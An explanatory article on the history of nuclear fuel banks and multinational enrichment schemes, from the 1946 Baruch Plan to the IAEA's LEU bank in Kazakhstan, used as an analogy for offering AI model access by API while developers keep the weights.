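# Nuclear fuel banks and centralized enrichment as a model for AI access without model weights

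## What are uranium enrichment and AI model weights, and why are they compared?

Nuclear fuel banks are reserves of reactor fuel for countries whose ordinary supply has failed. Fuel banks and enrichment plants owned jointly by several countries belong to a family of proposals going back to 1946. Each proposal offers countries an outside source of fuel so that they don't have to enrich uranium themselves, because enrichment can also make the explosive material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, runs a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Few countries have renounced enrichment in return for any of these offers.

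Writers on AI policy are interested in this history because developers of large AI models face a similar choice. A developer can let people around the world use a model over a network while keeping its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, on the developer's computers. This looks much like selling fuel while keeping the enrichment plant. The strength of the comparison depends on physical and legal details, most of them about uranium.

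### From mine to reactor

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of an element that behave alike chemically but differ in mass. Ordinary reactors rely on uranium-235, whose atoms split and release heat, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A few reactor types, such as the Canadian Candu, run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235.

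Enrichment comes fairly late in the process of making nuclear fuel. Miners dig the ore, and a mill turns it into uranium oxide, a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant then makes the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which is a gas at fairly low temperatures, and sends it to the enrichment plant. Every enrichment plant now in operation uses centrifuges, machines that spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward and the lighter ones collect near the middle. The plant produces a stream richer in uranium-235, which goes to a factory that makes it into fuel, and a stream of depleted waste, called "tails".

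By convention, uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons typically use about 90%. Ordinary power reactors use fuel at the bottom of the LEU range, but this is starting to change. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) describes advanced designs, including many small modular reactors, that will need more than 5% and in some cases close to 20%.

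Very few organisations sell enrichment. The World Nuclear Association put world capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million units (defined below) a year, and four operators held practically all of it. Russia's Rosatom had 27.1 million, about 44%. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, had 17.9 million, China's CNNC 8.9 million and France's Orano 7.5 million. Nuclear power stations operate in 31 countries, so a country with reactors normally buys enrichment from abroad, with or without a fuel bank. Enrichment makes up almost half the cost of the fuel but only about 5% of the cost of the electricity.

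The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A plant needs the right configuration and enough time to reach 90% enrichment, but no natural barrier stops it at 5% or 20%. Once uranium has reached reactor grade, most of the work of enriching it to 90% is already done.

### How much of the work is in the fuel

Enrichers measure effort in separative work units (SWU), which the physicist Paul Dirac introduced in 1941. An SWU measures how much isotope sorting was done, regardless of the machine or the energy it used. The old gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50.

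The calculation starts from two balances, which appear in teaching slides from the World Nuclear University (2025). Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let f, p and t be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 disappears:

F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

Together these fix how much feed a kilogram of product requires, namely (p − t) / (f − t) kilograms. To get from masses to effort, one more ingredient is necessary, the value function:

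V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and climbs as the material approaches purity in either direction. Both directions count because very clean waste is also an achievement of sorting. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.95%, near the top of what ordinary reactors use, takes 11.3 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 10.3 kg of waste at 0.3%. The values are V(0.0495) = 2.66, V(0.003) = 5.77 and V(0.00711) = 4.87. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed term gives 2.66 + 59.52 − 55.09, or about 7.1 SWU. A kilogram enriched to 90% requires many more SWU.

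| Product (1 kg) | Natural uranium in | Waste out, at 0.3% | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor grade, 4.95% | 11.3 kg | 10.3 kg | 7.1 SWU |
| Weapons grade, 90% | 218.2 kg | 217.2 kg | 192.9 SWU |

These figures depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. A plant that extracts more of it needs less natural uranium but more enrichment work, so enrichers adjust the level as prices change. In the World Nuclear Association's example, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 and 8.9 SWU if it contains 0.20%.

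Going by the table, weapons-grade uranium looks like a different undertaking, at 27 times the work per kilogram. But the comparison is misleading, because a kilogram at 90% contains far more uranium-235 than a kilogram at 4.95%. Suppose a state already has the 4.95% material and enriches that. If it lets the waste from this later stage fall only to 0.711%, the natural level, it can use that waste as fresh feed. Each kilogram at 90% then takes about 21 kg of the reactor-grade material and a further 43 SWU. The 21 kg already have 21 × 7.1, or roughly 150 SWU, behind them. Of the 193 SWU in a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, therefore, about 78% was complete when the material was still ordinary reactor fuel. (The share depends on the assumption about waste. With 0.3% at both stages it falls to about 71%.)

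The reason is mostly the amount of material the plant has to process. To enrich a tonne of natural uranium to 4.95%, it has to separate out and discard about 912 kg, nearly all of it uranium-238, which leaves only 88 kg to enrich further. For fuel enriched to just below 20%, which some advanced reactors will use, more than nine tenths of the work is already done by the same calculation.

A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 140,000 SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. By the formula above, with waste at 0.3%, the same amount of work would yield around 700 kg of uranium at 90%. An enrichment plant just big enough for a single power station is therefore modest by commercial standards but very large by military ones. This is why arms-control analysts worry about enrichment capacity itself and talk about a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce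 enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

When a supplier ships reactor fuel, it has already done three quarters of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. A country with centrifuges could do the rest, so fuel is safe to supply only where the recipient cannot enrich it further. A supplier who wants to prevent the spread of weapons therefore has to care more about the recipient's plants than about the fuel. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which chemical reprocessing can extract from spent fuel, and suppliers have generally tried to limit enrichment and reprocessing together.

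### What governments promised each other

Governments did not settle who may enrich uranium when they negotiated the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The word "enrichment" does not appear in the full text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article II, all other parties agree not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so that the agency can check that none of it goes into weapons. In return, Article IV preserves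 their "inalienable right" to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", as long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use.

Article IV of the NPT leaves unclear whether "production and use of nuclear energy" includes making one's own fuel. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, observes that the article neither specifically recognises a right to enrichment nor explicitly prohibits it. Mark Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, uses the negotiating record to show that the vagueness was deliberate. Some delegations proposed amendments that would have named fuel-cycle technology among the things a state has a right to, but these failed. The United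 States, which drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union, made clear that the promise of exchange would not override its export controls or compel any supplier to hand over technology.

Some of the failed amendments would also have created a treaty obligation to supply nuclear fuel. Without one, a country that gave up enrichment had to rely on whatever supply contracts it could get.

The negotiators did not forbid enrichment either. During the talks, American officials told other governments that enriching and stockpiling uranium would be permissible under safeguards, and they told the US Senate the same in 1968. *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk by James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, reproduces the key testimony from William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster said that whether a state was "manufacturing"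 a weapon depended on the purpose of its activity. Facts indicating that the aim was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach, but safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme would not be a breach. Acton reads the treaty as allowing almost anything short of building a bomb, as long as inspectors have access and the intent is peaceful, though he adds that intent is impossible to determine in practice. He also concedes that one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles a point of international law.

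Under the treaty, whether enrichment is legal depends on a state's intentions, but most of the physical work of getting to a bomb is done well before the state has to reveal them. Inspections help a great deal, because diverting material from a safeguarded enrichment plant risks detection. But Article X allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a state that withdraws keeps its centrifuges. Proposals to supply fuel from outside try to address this problem by persuading states not to use a technology that the treaty generally permits. States have long argued over the meaning of Article IV, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's latest review conference, in May 2026, ended in deadlock over Iran.

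### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The model's weights are numbers that represent the strength of each connection. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers train a model by showing it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, until its outputs improve. The largest part of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result with further training, including fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

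Training produces a file containing the model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes the weights as part of the model and notes that they usually stay fixed after deployment. A user's question is only an input, and the intermediate calculations it triggers do not persist after the computation ends. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs another load, but a model's weights are the same after it answers a billion questions, and they are also easy to copy.

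Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. The largest models need powerful hardware for inference, but much less computing power than for training, as Sastry and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone who obtains the weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. With enough chips, they can run the model privately and fine-tune it to behave in ways its developer never intended.

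Most people who use a leading model don't have access to its weights. They use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one piece of software send requests to another. The provider's computers receive the request, run inference, and send back only the output. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that this arrangement lets the developer charge for use and apply model safeguards, which are filters and checks meant to stop misuse and accidents. It also notes that API customers can typically query the model but not change it, although some providers let them fine-tune a custom version. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Outsiders then have unrestricted access, and the developer can no longer charge them or enforce rules of use.

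There are many ways to provide access to an AI model between a public website and a free download. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) argues that debate about AI had focused too much on which information to publish or conceal, and that the better question is how to arrange people's access to the technology. Shevlane favors controlled, arm's-length interaction. He allows that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that bodies other than the developer could make them.

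### Supplying the product, keeping the plant

Uranium enrichment and AI are compared because in both a supplier can provide the product and keep the means of making it. A fuel supplier ships LEU and keeps the centrifuges, and an AI provider sends out answers and keeps the weights. In both cases the recipient is supposed to get the civilian benefit without the ability to turn it into something dangerous. Writers on AI governance draw the parallel in different places. Sastry and colleagues liken training to enrichment, with the AI chip as the centrifuge and the data centre as the plant. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines a joint project of the United States and its allies that would train the most advanced models, then either serve them centrally by API or pass the weights to licensed bodies in member countries. Belfield likens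 the transfer of weights, rather than API access, to a central plant shipping LEU. Like LEU, the transferred weights would require inspections, in this case to stop the licensed bodies from copying the model or fine-tuning it towards dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to published weights, which would let a person with moderate skill in machine learning bypass the computing requirements of training altogether. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon, by contrast, has often not been enough to get one.

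## What schemes were proposed to supply fuel in place of national enrichment?

Every scheme to supply fuel from outside has come with conditions. In 1946 the United States asked governments to hand over their uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material to an international body, which would run most of the world's nuclear industry. The fuel bank that the IAEA's governing board approved in 2010 required less and offered less. A country had to accept inspections and pay for the fuel, but it could go on building its own enrichment plant. The bank was a backup for a commercial market that already worked well.

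### International ownership, 1946

The first scheme came from the US State Department in March 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, had asked a board of consultants under David Lilienthal how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and do all the mining. The Authority would also build and run every plant that could produce bomb material, whether by separating isotopes or by making plutonium in large reactors.

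Countries could still have research reactors and, after some years, power stations. They would lease the fuel from the Authority, whose staff would visit the reactors. The Authority would "denature" the fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it could not be used in a bomb without a lot of further processing. For uranium, this was much the same as keeping the enrichment low.

The consultants chose ownership because they didn't believe inspection could work by itself. An inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what it is for if countries may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, whereas any plant outside the Authority is a violation if only the Authority may enrich. As the consultants put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The NPT later made the legality of enrichment depend on its purpose instead.

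An international plant still has to be in some country, and that country could seize it. The consultants wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil. This was only a partial answer, because a country could still use a seized plant to make a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, estimated that it might have one within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

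Baruch's speech, reproduced in full in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design and added penalties for violations. Seizing a plant or making bomb material would be an international crime, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was operating effectively, and it would release its technical knowledge in stages.

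Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, described the proposal to Washington as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks, which only the United States had.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to surrender its veto, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. And in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes the Soviet government as wanting to look reasonable but not expecting a deal. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii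 Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman wouldn't either.

If Gromyko was right, better drafting would not have saved the plan. Even so, its terms favored the United States, which could keep its weapons until it judged the controls adequate, while the Soviet Union had to give up its route to a bomb at the start. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked their adoption. The commission reported an impasse in 1948 after more than 200 meetings, according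 to an IAEA account.

### Eisenhower's bank

After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, there was no monopoly left to internationalise. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much less demanding scheme in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He called for "a bank of fissionable material" (quoted in Rauf 2015). Governments would contribute uranium and other material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful uses, above all electricity for parts of the world that were short of power.

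Eisenhower asked the recipients only to use the material peacefully. He asked more of the nuclear powers, since one aim was to draw material out of their military stocks. No country had to renounce enrichment, and few could enrich uranium at the time. The speech led to the founding of the IAEA, but it also started the wide spread of civilian nuclear knowledge, and some later schemes were attempts to contain the results.

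The IAEA's founding Statute, which 81 countries approved in 1956, included the idea of a fuel bank. According to the IAEA's *The Broker Function of the IAEA* (1973), seven of the Statute's 23 articles deal with supply. In *Roles of the Agency* (2006), Rautenbach, writing as the IAEA's legal adviser, interpreted the Statute as allowing the agency to buy or accept nuclear fuel, hold its own stock and sell it to member states. A government that contributes material cannot reserve it for a recipient it favours, and the agency may not attach political conditions incompatible with the Statute.

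The United States initially promised the IAEA uranium containing 5,070 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. Enriched to 4.95%, this would make about 104 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, somewhat more than the 90 tonnes the IAEA later planned for its bank in Kazakhstan. But the suppliers kept the material at home until someone requested it, and few did. When the supplier governments were asked in the late 1960s about increasing the supply, they replied that the material they had offered before 1960 was still largely unused. The agency arranged about 160 transactions in the six years to 1973, ranging from milligrams to several kilograms and nearly all for research. The first request to supply enrichment for a full-scale power reactor, from Mexico, had only just arrived.

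Most governments preferred to deal directly with a supplier. The 1973 article does not fully explain why, but the procedure it describes suggests a reason. A country that went through the IAEA normally got the supplier's usual price and terms, but it also had to submit its project to the agency's Board of Governors and conclude two agreements. Enrichment capacity was in oversupply during the 1960s, so a country on good terms with Washington gained little from the extra steps. The agency was more useful to countries that could not get material otherwise, and some used it for that reason.

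### Ten years of talks, 1977–1987

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor. Oil prices had just jumped, and American officials expected nuclear power to spread quickly, along with plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), President Jimmy Carter responded by convening the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in October 1977. Carter particularly opposed the civilian use of plutonium, and he hoped INFCE would show that countries should dispose of spent fuel as waste instead of reprocessing it.

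INFCE involved 66 countries, 134 working-group meetings and some 25,000 pages of report material, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* (1980) by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions. Governments had agreed from the start that it would be a technical study and not a negotiation, so the results were not binding. The participants also did not give Carter the finding he wanted. They declined to single out any fuel cycle as more prone to proliferation than another, and concluded that the decision to acquire nuclear weapons is essentially political.

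The US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, before the study was finished. The Act generally allowed nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also extended the American right to consent before a customer reprocessed or enriched material, and it required the United States to renegotiate almost all its existing nuclear cooperation agreements. Customers who had come to discuss reliable supply could see their largest supplier changing the terms of contracts already signed.

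INFCE recommended long-term assurances of supply linked to effective safeguards, and in June 1980 the IAEA's Board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out how to provide them. About 50 member states attended and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. According to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), one working group drafted principles for nuclear cooperation while another looked at emergency and backup mechanisms, starting from a Yugoslav paper. After its fifth session, in April 1982, the committee saw "good prospects" for a consensus text on principles. It ended its work in 1987 without agreeing on a mechanism.

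Countries disagreed over the conditions of supply. The main suppliers wanted, at a minimum, IAEA safeguards on everything they sold and on any nuclear material produced with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries wanted safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, including those that used no imports. Importing countries outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and Fischer writes that some would happily have done without safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), all the initiatives of the 1970s and 1980s failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a state had to promise in order to take part. These initiatives included a study of regional fuel centres and a plan for international plutonium storage.

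Supply guarantees also became less urgent, because the rapid growth in nuclear power and the uranium shortage that INFCE had forecast never came. Reactor orders largely stopped in much of the West, and by the mid-1990s most countries could buy fuel without difficulty if they accepted comprehensive safeguards. All importers except India, Israel and Pakistan had accepted them. The stricter suppliers thus got the condition they had failed to win in committee, without having to promise reliable supply in return.

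### The revival after 2003

In September 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, reopened the subject by proposing that civilian programmes use highly enriched uranium and plutonium only under multilateral control, and that everyone be assured of fuel. By then, inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work in NPT member countries, North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and a smuggling network was selling centrifuge technology. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) traces the debate that followed largely to the fear that more countries would acquire sensitive fuel-cycle plants.

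In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a working plant, and guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to countries that renounced both. Countries that already had plants would keep them, whereas ElBaradei's idea applied in principle to every country.

ElBaradei appointed an expert group in June 2004, chaired by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Its report came out in February 2005 as the document INFCIRC/640. The members did not all agree that multilateral arrangements were desirable or feasible, and they put forward five approaches for gradual introduction:

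1. Strengthen the commercial market through long-term contracts, fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks, with government backing.
2. Create international supply guarantees with the IAEA taking part, for instance as the administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Convert existing national plants to multinational ones, voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, particularly on a regional basis.
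5. If nuclear energy expands a great deal, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or continent.

Under the IAEA expert group's scheme, countries receiving a supply guarantee would renounce building and operating sensitive plants "at least for the duration of the respective supply contract" and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The group did not settle how much enrichment research these countries could still do. It did not favour requiring every country to renounce sensitive plants. That would change the bargain of the NPT, and the group thought countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if the rules bound all states and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm.

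The group also acknowledged limits to what a guarantee could achieve. The market was already reliable for most buyers. Over two years, for example, one nuclear power station in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A guarantee might reassure a country that feared dependence or had had bad experiences with suppliers, but it offered much less to a country that wanted enrichment for prestige or profit.

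Rauf counted about 12 proposals within four years of ElBaradei's initiative. The most ambitious was the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the Bush administration announced in February 2006. Supplier countries would lease fuel to other countries and take back the spent fuel, and the customers would refrain from enrichment and reprocessing. Taking the fuel back would have relieved customers of their most troublesome waste and the plutonium in it, but it was also the hardest part to deliver. The IAEA's experts had already warned that any leasing scheme needs an ironclad guarantee of removal, and that governments may find it politically difficult to accept spent fuel from other countries' reactors.

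In June 2006, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States presented a joint plan for reliable access to nuclear fuel to the IAEA. If a supplier cut off a customer for political reasons, other enrichment companies would take over the contract. If they could not, the customer could turn to reserves of low-enriched uranium (LEU). The plan covered countries that had chosen to buy fuel on the international market and were not pursuing enrichment or reprocessing. The six governments could plausibly say that they were not asking any country to give up its legal right to enrich or reprocess, although a country that exercised that right would lose the guarantee.

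Germany soon proposed a further plan of its own. In September 2006 its foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, suggested that a country cede control of a site to the IAEA, giving the site something like extraterritorial status. A group of states would pay for a commercial enrichment plant there and buy the centrifuges as a "black box", which they could use without learning how the machines worked. The IAEA would supervise the plant and decide on fuel releases under rules agreed in advance. Steinmeier wanted a new supplier independent of the existing ones, and he did not ask participants to renounce enrichment. The plan resembles the 1946 Authority on a very small scale, but a major difference is that every existing national plant would carry on as before.

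Two other proposals from these years made more practical progress. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million towards an LEU bank owned by the IAEA. Russia opened an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, where other countries could buy a share without gaining access to the enrichment technology, and later set aside a reserve of LEU there. The table groups the main schemes by what suppliers offered.

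| Type | Scheme | What states would receive | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full international ownership | Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Leased fuel for research and power reactors | National uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production |
| Physical reserve | Eisenhower's bank, 1953 | Material from the nuclear powers' stockpiles | Military use of that material |
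| Physical reserve | NTI proposal for an IAEA bank, 2006 | LEU after a cut-off | National enrichment, in the original offer |
| Backup contracts, with reserves behind them | Six-country plan, 2006 | Replacement suppliers, then LEU | Enrichment and reprocessing |
| Government-backed leasing contracts | Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006 | Leased fuel and removal of spent fuel | Enrichment and reprocessing, until 2007 |
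| Shared plant | Angarsk centre, 2007 | A share in a plant, without its technology | No formal renunciation, though Russia aimed it at states without enrichment |
| Shared plant | German plan, 2006–2008 | Fuel from a plant under IAEA supervision | No renunciation |

### How suppliers dropped the demand for renunciation

As soon as governments discussed the condition at the IAEA, many importing countries objected that it was a way of taking back what Article IV of the NPT had given them. Their objections mattered because the IAEA could not guarantee supply without its Board's approval, and the Board included many of the countries that the condition would bind. The IAEA Statute also gave the suppliers little support. At a special meeting on fuel assurances in September 2006, Rautenbach set out possible criteria for releasing fuel. He mentioned compliance with non-proliferation obligations and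 a supply cut-off for political reasons, but not renouncing enrichment, and added that the criteria had to be the same for every state that wanted to use the mechanism.

The United States softened its position the next year. In September 2007, 16 countries signed a statement of principles for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, under which participants would not give up any rights. The Obama administration cancelled the domestic part of the programme in 2009, and the partnership continued under another name as a discussion forum.

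NTI had originally described its bank as a reserve for countries that chose not to build their own fuel plants, but that restriction disappeared too. International Peace Institute (2010) noted that the IAEA's Board had actively considered only two of the many proposals, the Russian reserve at Angarsk and the IAEA bank. Some suspected that even these were an effort to erode Article IV rights. The Board approved the IAEA bank on 3 December 2010. A country could draw on the bank if its supply had failed, it could not get LEU by other means, it was complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it paid the full cost of replacing the fuel. The Board and member states stressed that the bank would not limit any country's choices about the fuel cycle.

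The suppliers probably lost less than it seems by not getting a promise to forgo enrichment. The promise the expert group had in mind might have lasted only as long as a supply contract, and a government that wanted a bomb badly enough to leave the NPT would hardly have kept it. Still, a written promise would have made a new enrichment plant an immediate warning sign, which is what the consultants of 1946 had wanted from international ownership. Under the IAEA's model supply agreement, a country promises not to enrich the delivered uranium further without the agency's consent, but it makes no such promise about uranium from other sources.

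## How does the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan work, and has it been used?

The IAEA's fuel bank is a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan that holds 60 steel cylinders of low-enriched uranium (LEU). The bank was fully stocked 13 years after the first offer of money. As of December 2026, no country is known to have asked for any of the uranium.

### From offer to full stock, 2006–2019

Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired NTI, announced its $50 million offer in Vienna in 2006. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, governments had to add $100 million and the IAEA had to approve the reserve. Buffett insisted that governments put in twice as much as he did because he wanted more from them than expressions of support. He also set a two-year deadline, which he later extended three times, by a year each time. NTI left the rest to the IAEA, including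 the choice of site and the rules on who could use the bank.

Raising money for the fuel bank was easier than agreeing on its rules. The United States pledged about $50 million in December 2007. Norway then pledged $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the European Union up to about €25 million (some $32 million at the time). Kuwait's pledge of $10 million in March 2009 took the total past the target.

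The IAEA's Board of Governors took another 21 months to approve the bank. On 3 December 2010, 28 of its 35 members voted for it and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against Russia's proposal for a similar reserve at Angarsk. Opposition seems to have weakened less than the two votes suggest, because none of those eight voted for the bank. According to the country-by-country tally in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, three had left the Board by then, four abstained and Pakistan was absent.

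India could not be a customer of the fuel bank because some of its nuclear plants are outside IAEA safeguards, but it voted for the bank and said it would like to take part as a supplier.

Kazakhstan, the only country to offer a site, made a formal offer in 2011, but it did not sign an agreement with the IAEA until August 2015. Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, blames the delay on inexperience on both sides and on the agency's demands. Under the agreement, the IAEA owns the uranium and rents the storage building for one euro a year. Kazakhstan paid for the building, which is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the city of Oskemen, and the plant's staff run it. The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless one side ends it.

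The building opened in August 2017, as Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (2017) reported, but it was empty. The IAEA still had to buy the uranium, which was the largest purchase in its history. France's Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's national uranium company, Kazatomprom, delivered the other 28 that December. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that Orano's cylinders went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train, which took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakhstan but was enriched at a plant in Russia. All the uranium in the bank has passed through Russia, although the bank was meant to make countries less dependent on any one supplier.

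The donors' money was meant to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. Rauf estimated in 2015 that the uranium, its cylinders and delivery would cost at least $130 million. By that estimate, most of the budget went into the uranium stock, which does not deteriorate in storage.

### How long 90 tonnes would last

The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU. Jawerth equates this with one full core for a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or with three reloads. Operators normally replace about a third of the core at a time, so at one reload a year the stock would last an operating reactor three years. This is consistent with the IAEA's description of the stock as enough to power a large city for three years. A new reactor would need the entire stock for its first core.

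These are rough figures. The US Department of Energy counts its own 230-tonne reserve as about six reloads of 38 tonnes each, and by that measure the bank holds little more than two reloads. Calculating from enrichment work gives a longer supply. At 7.1 SWU per kilogram, 90 tonnes enriched to 4.95% would take about 640,000 SWU to produce. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, so the stock would last about four and a half years.

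On any of these figures, the bank is tiny compared with the market, which Rauf says provides more than 380 reloads a year. It could fuel one large reactor for a few years, but not a country with a big nuclear programme. It also could not supply the advanced reactors that need uranium enriched to more than 5%.

### What a country has to do to get the uranium

The IAEA releases uranium from the bank only to a member state that cannot get it from the market, from another government or by any other means. For example, if a country has one large reactor and its supplier's government blocks the next delivery, the country must first try to buy elsewhere.

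The IAEA's criteria also require "exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer", and according to an NTI fact sheet, the cause of the disruption must not be technical or commercial. A blocked export licence would presumably count, but a price dispute or a breakdown at the supplier's plant would not. The IAEA's wording is loose enough that a Director General could probably interpret it broadly in an emergency.

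The other criteria concern safeguards. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the country. The criteria do not require the Additional Protocol, although the IAEA's expert group wanted that requirement in 2005.

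The Director General decides whether the country qualifies and keeps the Board informed. This is supposed to protect customers from a political vote on each request. But the Board can still indirectly stop a request, because an open safeguards issue disqualifies the country. Governments whose nuclear programmes are in dispute have the most reason to fear a political cut-off and are also the most likely to have an issue before the Board.

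Supplier governments could also have had a veto. They often attach conditions to nuclear material, known as "flags", which require the holder to get their consent before passing it on. Some wanted to flag the bank's uranium. According to Rauf, the IAEA's secretariat objected because a bank that needs a supplier's permission offers little protection against that supplier. The model supply agreement still mentions the agency's obligations to the countries the uranium came from, but the secretariat holds that these obligations cannot stop it from supplying an eligible country.

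The country then signs the model supply agreement. It agrees to use the uranium only for fuel at the power station that has lost its supply, and not to enrich it further, reprocess it or send it elsewhere without the IAEA's consent. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. They also cover material produced by using the uranium. The country does not have to renounce enrichment, and it could open its own enrichment plant and remain eligible as long as the plant was under safeguards.

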